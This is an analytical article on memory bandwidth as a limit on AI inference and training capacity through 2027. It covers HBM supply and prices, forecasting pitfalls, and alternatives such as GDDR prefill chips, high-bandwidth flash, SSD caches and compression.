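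Prefill complicates the picture, because the same hardware has to process the prompts. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, to users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. For B users, the work takes about

- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- reading and writing memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack can do prefill for one batch while it decodes another, so the slower of the two steps limits throughput. Memory is the limit up to about 870 users, and arithmetic beyond that. With 25,000-token prompts, the switch comes at 130 users because arithmetic grows faster than data movement as prompts get longer.

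These crossover points assume 100% hardware efficiency. Using Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth in the two formulas moves the first crossover from 870 users to about 4,500. Software that produces several tokens each time it reads the weights would bring the crossover back down to several hundred users. Any forecast that inference will be "limited by memory" therefore has to include the prompt length, the batch size and the software.

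### Training and reinforcement learning

Ordinary training resembles prefill. The model processes all the tokens in long passages of existing text in parallel, so it uses each weight thousands of times each time it is read from memory. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic. Some training steps, such as updating the weights after each batch, move a lot of data for little arithmetic, but they take up a small part of the time when batches are large. Training also needs plenty of memory capacity, because the chips have to hold intermediate results as well as weights.

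In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers requires decode, and answers to hard problems can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

For a rough estimate, suppose H100s train Llama 3 70B this way on answers with an average context of 8,000 tokens. Each chip's 80 GB can hold the 40 GB of compressed weights and the caches for 15 answers. At full memory bandwidth, it could generate about 630 tokens a second. Training on a token takes around six operations per weight, or 420 billion operations, so at peak speed each chip could train on about 2,360 tokens a second. Generating the answers would therefore take nearly four times as long as training on them, even though generation needs only a third of the arithmetic.

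The example ignores the many inefficiencies on both sides. Unlike companies serving customers, labs can also use the largest batch that fits, because nobody is waiting for the answers. But a lab that shifts computing from ordinary training to reinforcement learning still needs more bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic. Forecasts that treat all training as limited by arithmetic will therefore underestimate training's demand for HBM.

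### How much bandwidth AI companies have bought

Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million TB per second and grown 4.1-fold a year. It multiplies quarterly shipments of each chip designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei by that chip's HBM bandwidth. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and its successor, the H200, as one figure, so Epoch AI estimated how quickly buyers switched between them. The total ranges from 68 to 75 million TB per second, and growth from 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold a year, depending on choices about chip variants.

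The total counts chips shipped, so it includes some that are not in use because they are still in warehouses, have worn out, or have been retired.

Bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic over this period. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Ma and Patterson report the opposite trend for the decade before, when the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their bandwidth only 17-fold. Their comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't need, so it is a weak guide to AI work. Neither trend is certain to continue. Nvidia's GB300 racks have 50% more 4-bit arithmetic speed than its GB200 racks but the same bandwidth.

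Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM supply in 2025, measured by value. It estimated their use from chip sales, inventories and the memory on each chip, and compared this with Micron's estimates of the whole HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Both the usage and market estimates are uncertain. In about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the four companies used more HBM than the world produced.

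Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of these companies' chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The later figure could be from 60% to 67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain, or from 54% to 73% if the errors in every component's cost push the share in the same direction. The other components are the processor dies, the advanced packaging that joins them to the HBM, and parts such as circuit boards. The estimate leaves out the rest of the server and the building.

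The rising share doesn't mean HBM prices rose by the same proportion, because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on the H200. "Cost" here means what chip designers pay, which includes the memory makers' profit.

The four companies' spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Combined with the shares above, this implies that their HBM spending rose 2.7-fold, from roughly $12 billion to $32 billion. The whole HBM market grew only 1.9-fold, according to Micron's figures. The four companies evidently raised their share of it from about two-thirds to nine-tenths, partly because new American export controls cut off Chinese buyers, who had been stockpiling HBM in late 2024. The four companies can't repeat that gain, so their HBM purchases can now grow little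 faster than the market.

### What Epoch AI has found since

The component data end in 2025, but Epoch AI published several related updates in autumn 2026. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li measured inference capacity with an index introduced nine days earlier in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which rates chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as their arithmetic. If the index is right, a forecast of inference capacity based on arithmetic alone would have been over two-fifths too low after one year.

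In May, Epoch AI had modeled inference capacity as growing 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and prompt length. The newer figure suggests that inference hardware has improved faster than Epoch AI had assumed, though the two figures measure somewhat different things.

Demand may be growing even faster. In a May article, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens companies process was growing about tenfold a year. It also estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. That 40-fold difference equals about three years of growth at 3.4-fold a year, so a forecaster's assumption about prompt length can matter more than any assumption about hardware. The difference would be smaller for agents that reuse earlier work instead of processing the same long prompt again.

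### A simple forecast of bandwidth

The amount of bandwidth that AI companies can buy each year depends on their budgets and on its price:

growth in bandwidth bought = growth in HBM spending × growth in bandwidth per dollar

In Ma and Patterson's price series, HBM bandwidth became about 16% more expensive each year, while DDR4 bandwidth became 23% cheaper. The table combines these trends with HBM spending that grows 50% a year. The scenarios illustrate the formula and are not predictions.

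| Price of HBM bandwidth | Growth in bandwidth bought, one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 16% a year, as in 2023–2025 | 1.3× | 2.2× |
| Stays flat | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Falls 23% a year, like DDR4 in 2022–2025 | 2.0× | 7.5× |

All three one-year figures are far below Epoch AI's 4.1, because they aren't directly comparable with it. The formula gives the growth in purchases from one year to the next. Epoch AI's rate describes a running total that started near zero in 2022, and such a total grows quickly at first, even if yearly purchases grow more slowly. If companies buy 1 unit in the first year and then 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, the total grows 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth.

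To compare them, we have to convert the forecast to a total as well. If the total grew 4.1-fold in the year it reached 70 million TB per second, it started that year at about 17 million, and companies bought the other 53 million during the year.

| Growth in yearly purchases | Bought in the next year, million TB/s | New total, million TB/s | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 69 | 139 | 2.0× |
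| 1.5× | 79 | 149 | 2.1× |
| 2.0× | 106 | 176 | 2.5× |
| 4.1× | 217 | 287 | 4.1× |

Even after this correction, spending growth of 50% would mean a sharp slowdown, because yearly purchases would have to grow 4.1-fold to keep the total growing at that rate. Epoch AI published a similar pair of figures for computing power, whose installed total tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

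The 50% is a round number and is probably too low for the near future, since the four largest designers' HBM spending rose 2.7-fold in 2025. But the formula has a more basic weakness. Spending and price aren't independent in a shortage, because buyers who compete for a fixed supply push up both and get no more bandwidth. It is then safer to forecast from production:

growth in bandwidth = growth in HBM bits × growth in bandwidth per bit

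TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM bits to rise from 9% in 2026 to 13% in 2027. If we assume total DRAM output grows 15%, HBM bits grow about 1.7-fold. If HBM4 also goes from none of those bits to half of them, in stacks with the same capacity as HBM3E, average bandwidth per bit rises by 32% at the HBM4 standard's speed or 69% at Samsung's. Total HBM bandwidth then grows 2.2- to 2.8-fold. The true gain may be smaller because some HBM4 shipped in 2026, so its share did not start at zero.

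A slow switch to HBM4 would also reduce the gain. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that HBM3E will still make up 56% of the HBM bits in custom AI chips, such as Google's, in 2028.

At TrendForce's forecast prices, the same number of bits would cost buyers 3.7 times as much as in 2026. A forecast of new bandwidth based only on spending would therefore be far higher than what factories could supply.

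### Forecasting habits that fail

Forecasters often mistakenly apply the long decline in consumer memory prices to HBM. If the price of HBM bandwidth fell 36% a year, the long-run average for retail memory, while spending grew 50% a year, companies would buy 13 times as much bandwidth per year after three years. If the price instead kept rising 16% a year, they would buy only 2.2 times as much, and the first forecast would be six times too high.

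Using general figures for AI hardware leads to a similar error. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that AI chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Ma and Patterson's series implies that HBM bandwidth per dollar fell about 14% a year from 2023 to 2025. Overall performance per dollar could still rise because the chips' arithmetic improved so quickly, but decode benefits little from faster arithmetic.

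Forecasters can also go wrong by treating a shortage price as a production cost. If they do this with HBM's 2027 contract price, they will underestimate how much bandwidth companies can afford once memory makers' margins shrink. But prices won't necessarily return to their old trend soon, because new factories take a long time to open.

Ordinary DRAM prices are a poor substitute for HBM prices, even over a few months. Epoch AI wrote in a summary of its bandwidth estimate that demand for HBM made prices spike in early 2026, but Counterpoint found that HBM was cheaper that spring than a year earlier.

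Supply limits can mislead forecasters in the other direction. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* used supply-chain bottlenecks to predict that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 to December 2027. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. The forecast could still prove right if growth slows, but so far manufacturers and buyers have found ways around the bottlenecks faster than it assumed.

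### Is memory the tightest limit through 2027?

An AI chip needs processor dies, HBM and packaging, plus a data center with enough electricity to run it. The scarcest of these limits how many chips companies can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) argues that packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025, that memory then took its place, and that the memory shortage will last through 2027. The International Energy Agency also expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, according to an analysis cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

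| Component | Share of world supply used by the four designers in 2025 | Why the limit might ease or tighten |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Over 90% | Makers can move DRAM wafers to HBM, but new factories mostly open from 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | Over 90%, later 80–85% | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 |
| Advanced processor dies | About 12% | AI companies can outbid phone makers, but their needs are growing |

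These shares are a weaker measure of scarcity than they seem. AI companies use nearly all HBM because it has hardly any other customers, and they would do so even in a glut. HBM also took only about a fifth of DRAM wafers. Epoch AI considers processor dies a softer limit because AI companies can outbid phone makers for them, and the same argument applies to DRAM wafers. However, HBM makers need extra stacking and testing equipment to convert a DRAM line to HBM.

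The better argument for memory as the limit is that its supply can only grow slowly. TSMC, which does nearly all of the packaging, raised its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, but DRAM makers can't double their output in a year. Epoch AI reports that all three HBM makers have effectively sold out and that large customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and equipment.

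Packaging is nearly as tight a limit as HBM supply. In March 2026, Counterpoint Research described TSMC's packaging capacity as still constrained, with Google and others considering a packaging method from Intel instead. If HBM supply grows by more than half in 2027 and packaging doesn't keep up, packaging could become the tighter limit again. Nvidia's Rubin also needs TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which phone makers want too. Epoch AI expects advanced processor capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

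Google's chips are evidence that no limit has stopped growth so far. Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, shipped about 65% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. This shows that a large buyer could still get much more HBM within three months, though one company's growth could come at its rivals' expense.

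Electricity is harder to compare because it limits how many chips companies can run, while Epoch AI's bandwidth figures count chips when they ship. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's projection that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and got about four times as much computing power each year, so its computing per unit of power rose by only about a third a year. If the whole industry improved at that rate and its electricity use grew 25% a year, its computing power would grow only about 1.7-fold a year, far slower than it has grown so far.

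Either AI data centers will use much more electricity than the agency projects, or power will become a severe limit before 2030. Power doesn't yet seem to be the main limit on chip purchases, because companies that couldn't power their chips would have little reason to finance HBM factories. But some companies may be ordering chips before they have secured the electricity, in which case the first sign of a power shortage would be unused chips.

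Memory is therefore the most likely limit on AI chip production through 2027, but the evidence doesn't rule out packaging, and in some regions power may already matter more. A shortage of HBM reduces capacity more than bandwidth because chip designers can switch to shorter stacks. In the Llama example with 8,000 tokens of context, switching from 12-die to 8-die stacks would cut the number of requests a chip has room for from 94 to 57, but would lower its maximum output by only 8%, from about 5,380 tokens a second to 4,930. The saved dies could supply 50% more chips, raising total output by more than a third if there were enough packaging, processor dies and power. Models with far more weights would lose more from the smaller stacks because the weights would fill much of the memory.

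## Whether other kinds of memory can ease the bandwidth limit

Shorter stacks make a fixed supply of HBM go further, and high prices give chip designers and cloud providers reasons to look for other savings. For a group of AI chips, the earlier ceiling on decode becomes

tokens per second ≤ HBM bandwidth × share of it available for decode / bytes read per token

Extra memory capacity can also help indirectly, because larger batches lower the number of bytes read per token.

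### GDDR chips for prefill, HBM chips for decode

Prefill hardly uses HBM's bandwidth. In *HBM Is Not All You Need*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, and found that it left about 97% of its HBM bandwidth idle during prefill of 4,000-token prompts. They built a system in which four Tenstorrent chips with GDDR memory do the prefill and one A100 does the decode. A Tenstorrent chip costs about $1,300, a twelfth of the price of an A100 by their accounting.

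The system has to move each request's KV cache from Tenstorrent's chips to Nvidia's A100. For a model with 32 billion weights and an 8,000-token prompt, the cache takes up about 2 GB. The Tenstorrent chips use an 8-bit number format, which halves that size, and they send each layer's share of the cache while computing later layers. The A100 converts the numbers to 16 bits when it needs them.

Wei and colleagues compared this system with two A100s, one for each phase. They measured goodput, the rate at which a system can serve requests while at least 90% of them meet speed targets for the first token and later ones. The last column is calculated from the number of A100s in each system.

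| Qwen3 model | Prompt and answer, tokens | Goodput | Goodput per dollar | Goodput per HBM chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 512 and 512 | 0.5× | 0.8× | 1.1× |
| 8 billion | 1,024 and 384 | 2.3× | 3.5× | 4.6× |
| 14 billion | 2,048 and 256 | 3.2× | 4.8× | 6.4× |
| 32 billion | 4,096 and 64 | 1.9× | 3.0× | 3.7× |

The smallest model did worse because a single A100 processes a short prompt faster than the four GDDR chips. Even then, each HBM chip served about as many requests as before.

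Other systems would probably save less. The answers in these tests were short, while a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens and spend most of its time on decode. The A100s also ran prefill at 16 bits, so some of the advantage came from the number format. For the largest model, an idealized system that used the same five chips without splitting requests came within about 10% of the new system's goodput.

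The gain is also limited. If prefill takes up a share s of HBM chips' time, moving all of it to other chips multiplies decode capacity by 1 / (1 − s), which is a gain of a third if s is 25% and a doubling if s is 50%. An operator can get this gain only once.

GDDR comes from the same DRAM factories as HBM, but it needs no stacking and, according to the *Commercial Times* estimates, uses less than half as much wafer area per bit. Wei and colleagues estimate that HBM3E costs about three times as much per gigabyte as GDDR, but the gap has probably narrowed because conventional DRAM prices have risen faster. Suitable GDDR chips are already on sale, so using them could affect forecasts for 2027.

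### How high-bandwidth flash works

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a stack of NAND flash dies that sits close to the processor, as HBM does. Ma and Patterson compare a planned HBF stack with an HBM4 stack running below its maximum speed. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | HBF | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Time to read the whole stack | 313 milliseconds | 29 milliseconds |
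| Delay before data arrive | Microseconds | 0.01–0.1 microseconds |
| Data per read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Power | Under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Rewriting | Wears out the cells | Practically unlimited |

A processor that had to read a full HBF stack for each token could generate only about three tokens a second. HBF therefore suits data that the processor keeps nearby but mostly doesn't read for each token. Mixture-of-experts models are a good match because they use only a few groups of weights, called experts, for each token.

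Flash makes up for its slow reads by doing many at once. Each die contains sections called planes that work in parallel:

read bandwidth = planes × bytes per page / time to read a page

*Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a future flash stack has 400 planes, each delivering a 4,096-byte page in one microsecond, which gives about 1.6 TB per second. A projection in the paper from the fastest flash available today has 256 planes, each taking three microseconds per page, which gives 0.35 TB per second. Writing a page takes about 100 microseconds, so even the faster stack could write only 16 GB per second.

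Son and colleagues simulated GPUs with HBF in place of seven or all eight HBM stacks. At HBF's target speed, eight of these GPUs could serve 1.3 to 5.3 times as many requests at once as eight ordinary GPUs, while taking no more than a tenth of a second per token. At the speed projected from existing flash, they often served fewer requests than ordinary GPUs and left up to 95% of the flash capacity unused. In most scenarios, storing KV caches in the flash for three years also required more than the 100,000 rewrites that even durable flash can withstand.

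### When high-bandwidth flash saves money

Weights don't change while a model serves users, so storing only weights in HBF avoids most of the wear. An, Li and Du (2026) simulated this arrangement for nine models in *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?*, with active KV caches in ordinary memory. They assumed each stack could sustain only 281 GB per second because they limited its power to 20 watts.

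HBF reduced the number of GPUs needed in 98 of 468 comparisons. Only 224 could have shown a reduction, because in the others one of the systems missed its speed targets or the conventional system already needed just one GPU. In 29 further cases, only the system with HBF met the targets.

| Workload | Comparisons in which HBF saved GPUs |
|---|---|
| Conversations that pause and resume | 40 of 108 |
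| Short chats | 39 of 108 |
| Questions about long documents | 17 of 108 |
| Sessions in which a model uses tools | 0 of 108 |
| Offline jobs | 2 of 36 |

Fewer GPUs don't guarantee a lower bill, because HBF costs money too. The highest price at which a stack still pays for itself is

break-even price, in GPUs = GPUs saved / HBF stacks added

For example, Meta's Muse Spark Open needed 16 GPUs similar to Nvidia's H200 to serve short chats at the middle speed target. Two GPUs with a total of eight HBF stacks could do the same work, so the switch would break even if each stack cost 14 / 8 = 1.75 times as much as a GPU. Of the 98 reductions in GPU count, 63 would save money if a stack cost half as much as a GPU, and 42 would if it cost the same.

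These results depend heavily on the assumptions. When An and colleagues retested 14 of the reductions, only two remained in all nine settings. Limiting the flash link to 64 GB per second alone eliminated 11 of the 14. The main simulation allowed up to 2 TB per second for each GPU, so a forecast that relies on these savings also relies on a very fast link.

The benefit mostly disappears in large installations. The short-chat examples involve only four users, and a conventional system needs many GPUs just to hold the model. With 100 GPUs serving chats, HBF tied with conventional memory in 16 comparisons and lost in nine. It still helped some very large offline jobs on GPUs with little memory, raising output 16- to 26-fold for three models. But companies that serve millions of users buy most of the HBM, and they already share each model's weights among many requests.

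Sessions in which a model uses tools are also a growing source of demand for memory, so finding no GPU savings in these sessions weakens the case that HBF could relieve the shortage.

### A less favorable test, and the cost of bandwidth

In *HBF Sucks?*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) simulated replacing the SSDs that store KV caches with HBF. They kept the software unchanged and replayed two-hour records of requests to Alibaba's cloud service. Average response times were 2 to 5.5 times those of the SSD system.

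The new flash was faster than the SSDs, but it took up space in the processor's package and left the GPU with half as much of its fastest memory. The faster flash hardly helped. If reading from storage accounts for a fraction f of the response time, and the storage becomes k times as fast, then

fraction of time saved = f × (1 − 1/k)

Making the flash 3.75 times as fast saved less than 1%, so even flash with no delay could have saved only about 1%.

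KV caches were also a poor fit for flash because the system wrote more data than it read back. It wrote 48–140 TB a day, which would wear out the flash in roughly 9 to 27 months. To last five years, the flash could take only 21.7 TB a day. Because HBF sits inside the processor's package, an operator couldn't replace it the way they would a worn SSD. In the heat model, a stack reached its 80°C limit at 202 GB per second.

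Li and colleagues tested a use that suits HBF badly, while An and colleagues tested one that suits it well. Together, the simulations support using HBF for weights and other data that rarely change, provided it doesn't displace too much HBM.

OXMIQ, a GPU design company, modeled a rack of 72 GPUs running the trillion-weight Kimi K2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. At the same cost and power, replacing HBM with HBF raised capacity 14-fold, from 20.7 TB to 294.9 TB, but lowered bandwidth by 42%, from 1,584 to 922 TB per second. Each GPU could then hold the whole model, instead of sharing it among eight GPUs.

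### When high-bandwidth flash might arrive

In August 2025, Sandisk planned to deliver the first samples of HBF memory in the second half of 2026 and expected samples of AI devices using it in early 2027. A year later, it had finished designing its first die and was aiming for samples in 2027 and mass production in 2028, according to analysts' notes in TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026). The factory was still making that first die in late October, 赵 reported, and Sandisk had left HBF out of its long-term financial forecasts.

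Sandisk and SK hynix published the first open HBF specification in August 2026. Sandisk (2026) announced that Google and the chip designer Tenstorrent had joined the group developing it. According to TrendForce, Nvidia, the largest HBM buyer, had not announced any plans to use HBF by then. HBF is therefore unlikely to have much effect on AI capacity before 2029, even if mass production starts on time.

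HBF would be made in flash factories, so it wouldn't compete directly for DRAM wafers, and flash supply is likely to loosen in 2027. But it needs stacking, a base die and advanced packaging, which is already nearly as scarce as HBM.

### SSDs that hold the KV cache

When a user returns to a conversation, a system can either process the whole text again or load the KV cache it saved last time. Loading is usually much faster. For Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, the cache is 42 GB, which one fast SSD can read in about three seconds at 14 GB per second. An H100 running at its peak speed would take at least 18 seconds to compute it again.

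But an SSD is far too slow for decode itself. If the chip had to read the cache from that drive for every token, a 1,000-token answer would take 50 minutes. The system therefore copies the cache into HBM first, so decode still needs as much HBM bandwidth as before.

赵 reported that in a laboratory test by Sandisk, which sells SSDs, a system with SSDs produced about three times as many tokens as one that relied only on DRAM and HBM, and used about 75% less energy. If the energy figure is per token, most of the saving comes from the higher output, because tripling output at the same power cuts energy per token by 67%. The gain depends on how often users return to old text. In the records that Li and colleagues used, the share of cache blocks that appeared in more than one request ranged from 6% to 47%.

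Saving caches on SSDs gives HBM chips more time for decode if the same chips also do prefill. If GDDR chips already handle prefill, the SSDs mainly reduce the number of GDDR chips needed. Multiplying the savings from SSDs and GDDR together would therefore count part of the benefit twice.

Companies can already buy SSDs, which use mostly flash and some DRAM. DeepSeek runs a disk-based cache for its customers, so current figures for AI capacity already include some of the benefit. Sandisk is exploring whether durable flash that stores one bit per cell could replace some of the DRAM in AI systems. Its chief executive put the cost difference at 20- to 40-fold. Replacing DRAM with flash would free DRAM wafers, but it would not speed up decode.

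### Memory stacked on or beside logic

Placing memory on top of a processor, instead of along its edges, would allow connections across the whole surface, but the processor's heat would then have to escape through the memory.

Ma and Patterson describe a more modest change, putting small processors in the base die at the bottom of an HBM stack. The bandwidth stays the same, but moving data takes a third to a half of the power. Li and colleagues simulated such a processor for attention, the part of a model that reads the KV cache. It cut attention time by 43% but changed the median decode time by less than 1%, because other work took up most of each decoding step.

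Long, Hao and colleagues (2026) modeled a more radical design in *Upright DRAM on Logic*. In this design, DRAM dies stand on edge on top of the processor, and liquid flows between them. Several groups are developing upright memory, but the processors in the results below exist only as models.

| Memory arrangement | With contacts already demonstrated | With contacts expected in future |
|---|---|---|
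| Upright DRAM on the processor | 2.6 TB/s | 45.2 TB/s |
| HBM beside the processor | 8.9 TB/s | 14.9 TB/s |

Today's contacts are too large for enough connections to fit along the edge of a die, so upright memory would be less than a third as fast as HBM. With the smaller contacts, it would be three times as fast as HBM and deliver 2.1 to 2.4 times as many tokens. Long and colleagues also tried putting HBM on top of the processor, but overheating limited the best design to 3.1 TB per second.

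Upright memory would still need DRAM wafers, but it would get more bandwidth from each one. The future design would deliver about twice as much bandwidth per gigabyte as future HBM placed beside the processor. That advantage depends on contacts that aren't yet ready for this use, so a forecast to 2030 should probably leave upright memory out.

Companies can also try to keep a whole model in SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. SRAM doesn't need DRAM factories and has very high bandwidth, but a chip holds too little of it. Cerebras and Groq both tried this approach and later had to add DRAM, according to Ma and Patterson.

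### Software that shrinks weights and caches

Storing each number in fewer bits reduces both the room a model needs and the data it reads for each token. For the KV cache,

bytes per token of context = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, that comes to the 327,680 bytes used in the previous section. Model designers can reduce any of these factors, but software can change the number of bytes per number without requiring a new model.

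Suppose an operator halves the cache to 8 bits per number on the chip with eight HBM4 stacks. With 64 requests of 8,000 tokens each, the chip reads 124 GB per step instead of 208 GB, so its maximum output rises by 68%, from about 5,050 tokens a second to 8,460. The number of requests that fit in memory doubles, from 94 to 189.

Wei and colleagues measured how this kind of compression affects accuracy by running two models on mathematics problems, first with 16-bit numbers and then with 8-bit numbers throughout. With 8-bit numbers, the 32-billion-weight model scored two percentage points lower on each of two difficult competition tests, while the 8-billion-weight model scored 1 point higher on one and 7.5 points higher on the other. Rounding is unlikely to have made the smaller model better at mathematics, so chance probably accounts for much of these differences. Wei and colleagues concluded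 that decode should stay at 16 bits, but their results are too mixed to settle the question.

Compression needs no new factories and works on chips companies already own, but many companies have already used much of the potential saving on weights. The Llama example is based on about 4.6 bits per weight, and OXMIQ assumed 4 bits for Kimi K2. Going from 4 bits to 2 would save only a quarter as many bytes as going from 16 to 8, with more risk to accuracy.

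### Adjusting a forecast

| Option | Needs DRAM wafers? | Effect on decode | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR chips for prefill | Yes, but fewer per bit than HBM | Frees HBM chips | 2027 |
| High-bandwidth flash | No, apart from any DRAM kept beside it | Mainly adds capacity | From about 2029 |
| SSDs for KV caches | A little | Saves repeated prefill | Now |
| Upright DRAM on logic | Yes | Adds bandwidth | Probably after 2030 |
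| Compression | No | Fewer bytes per token | Now |

None of the new kinds of memory will add much bandwidth through 2027, so forecasters should adjust mainly for how companies use HBM until then. For example, if new HBM bandwidth grows 2.5-fold in 2027, near the middle of the earlier estimate, the share available for decode on the new chips rises from 70% to 85%, and compression cuts the bytes read per token by 20%, then those chips' decode capacity grows 3.8-fold (2.5 × 0.85/0.70 × 1/0.80).

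That rate couldn't continue for long. The share available for decode can't exceed 100%, so it could add at most another 18% after 2027. Longer contexts also offset the savings from compression. If the average context doubles, compressing the cache to half its size only returns the amount of data read to its original level.
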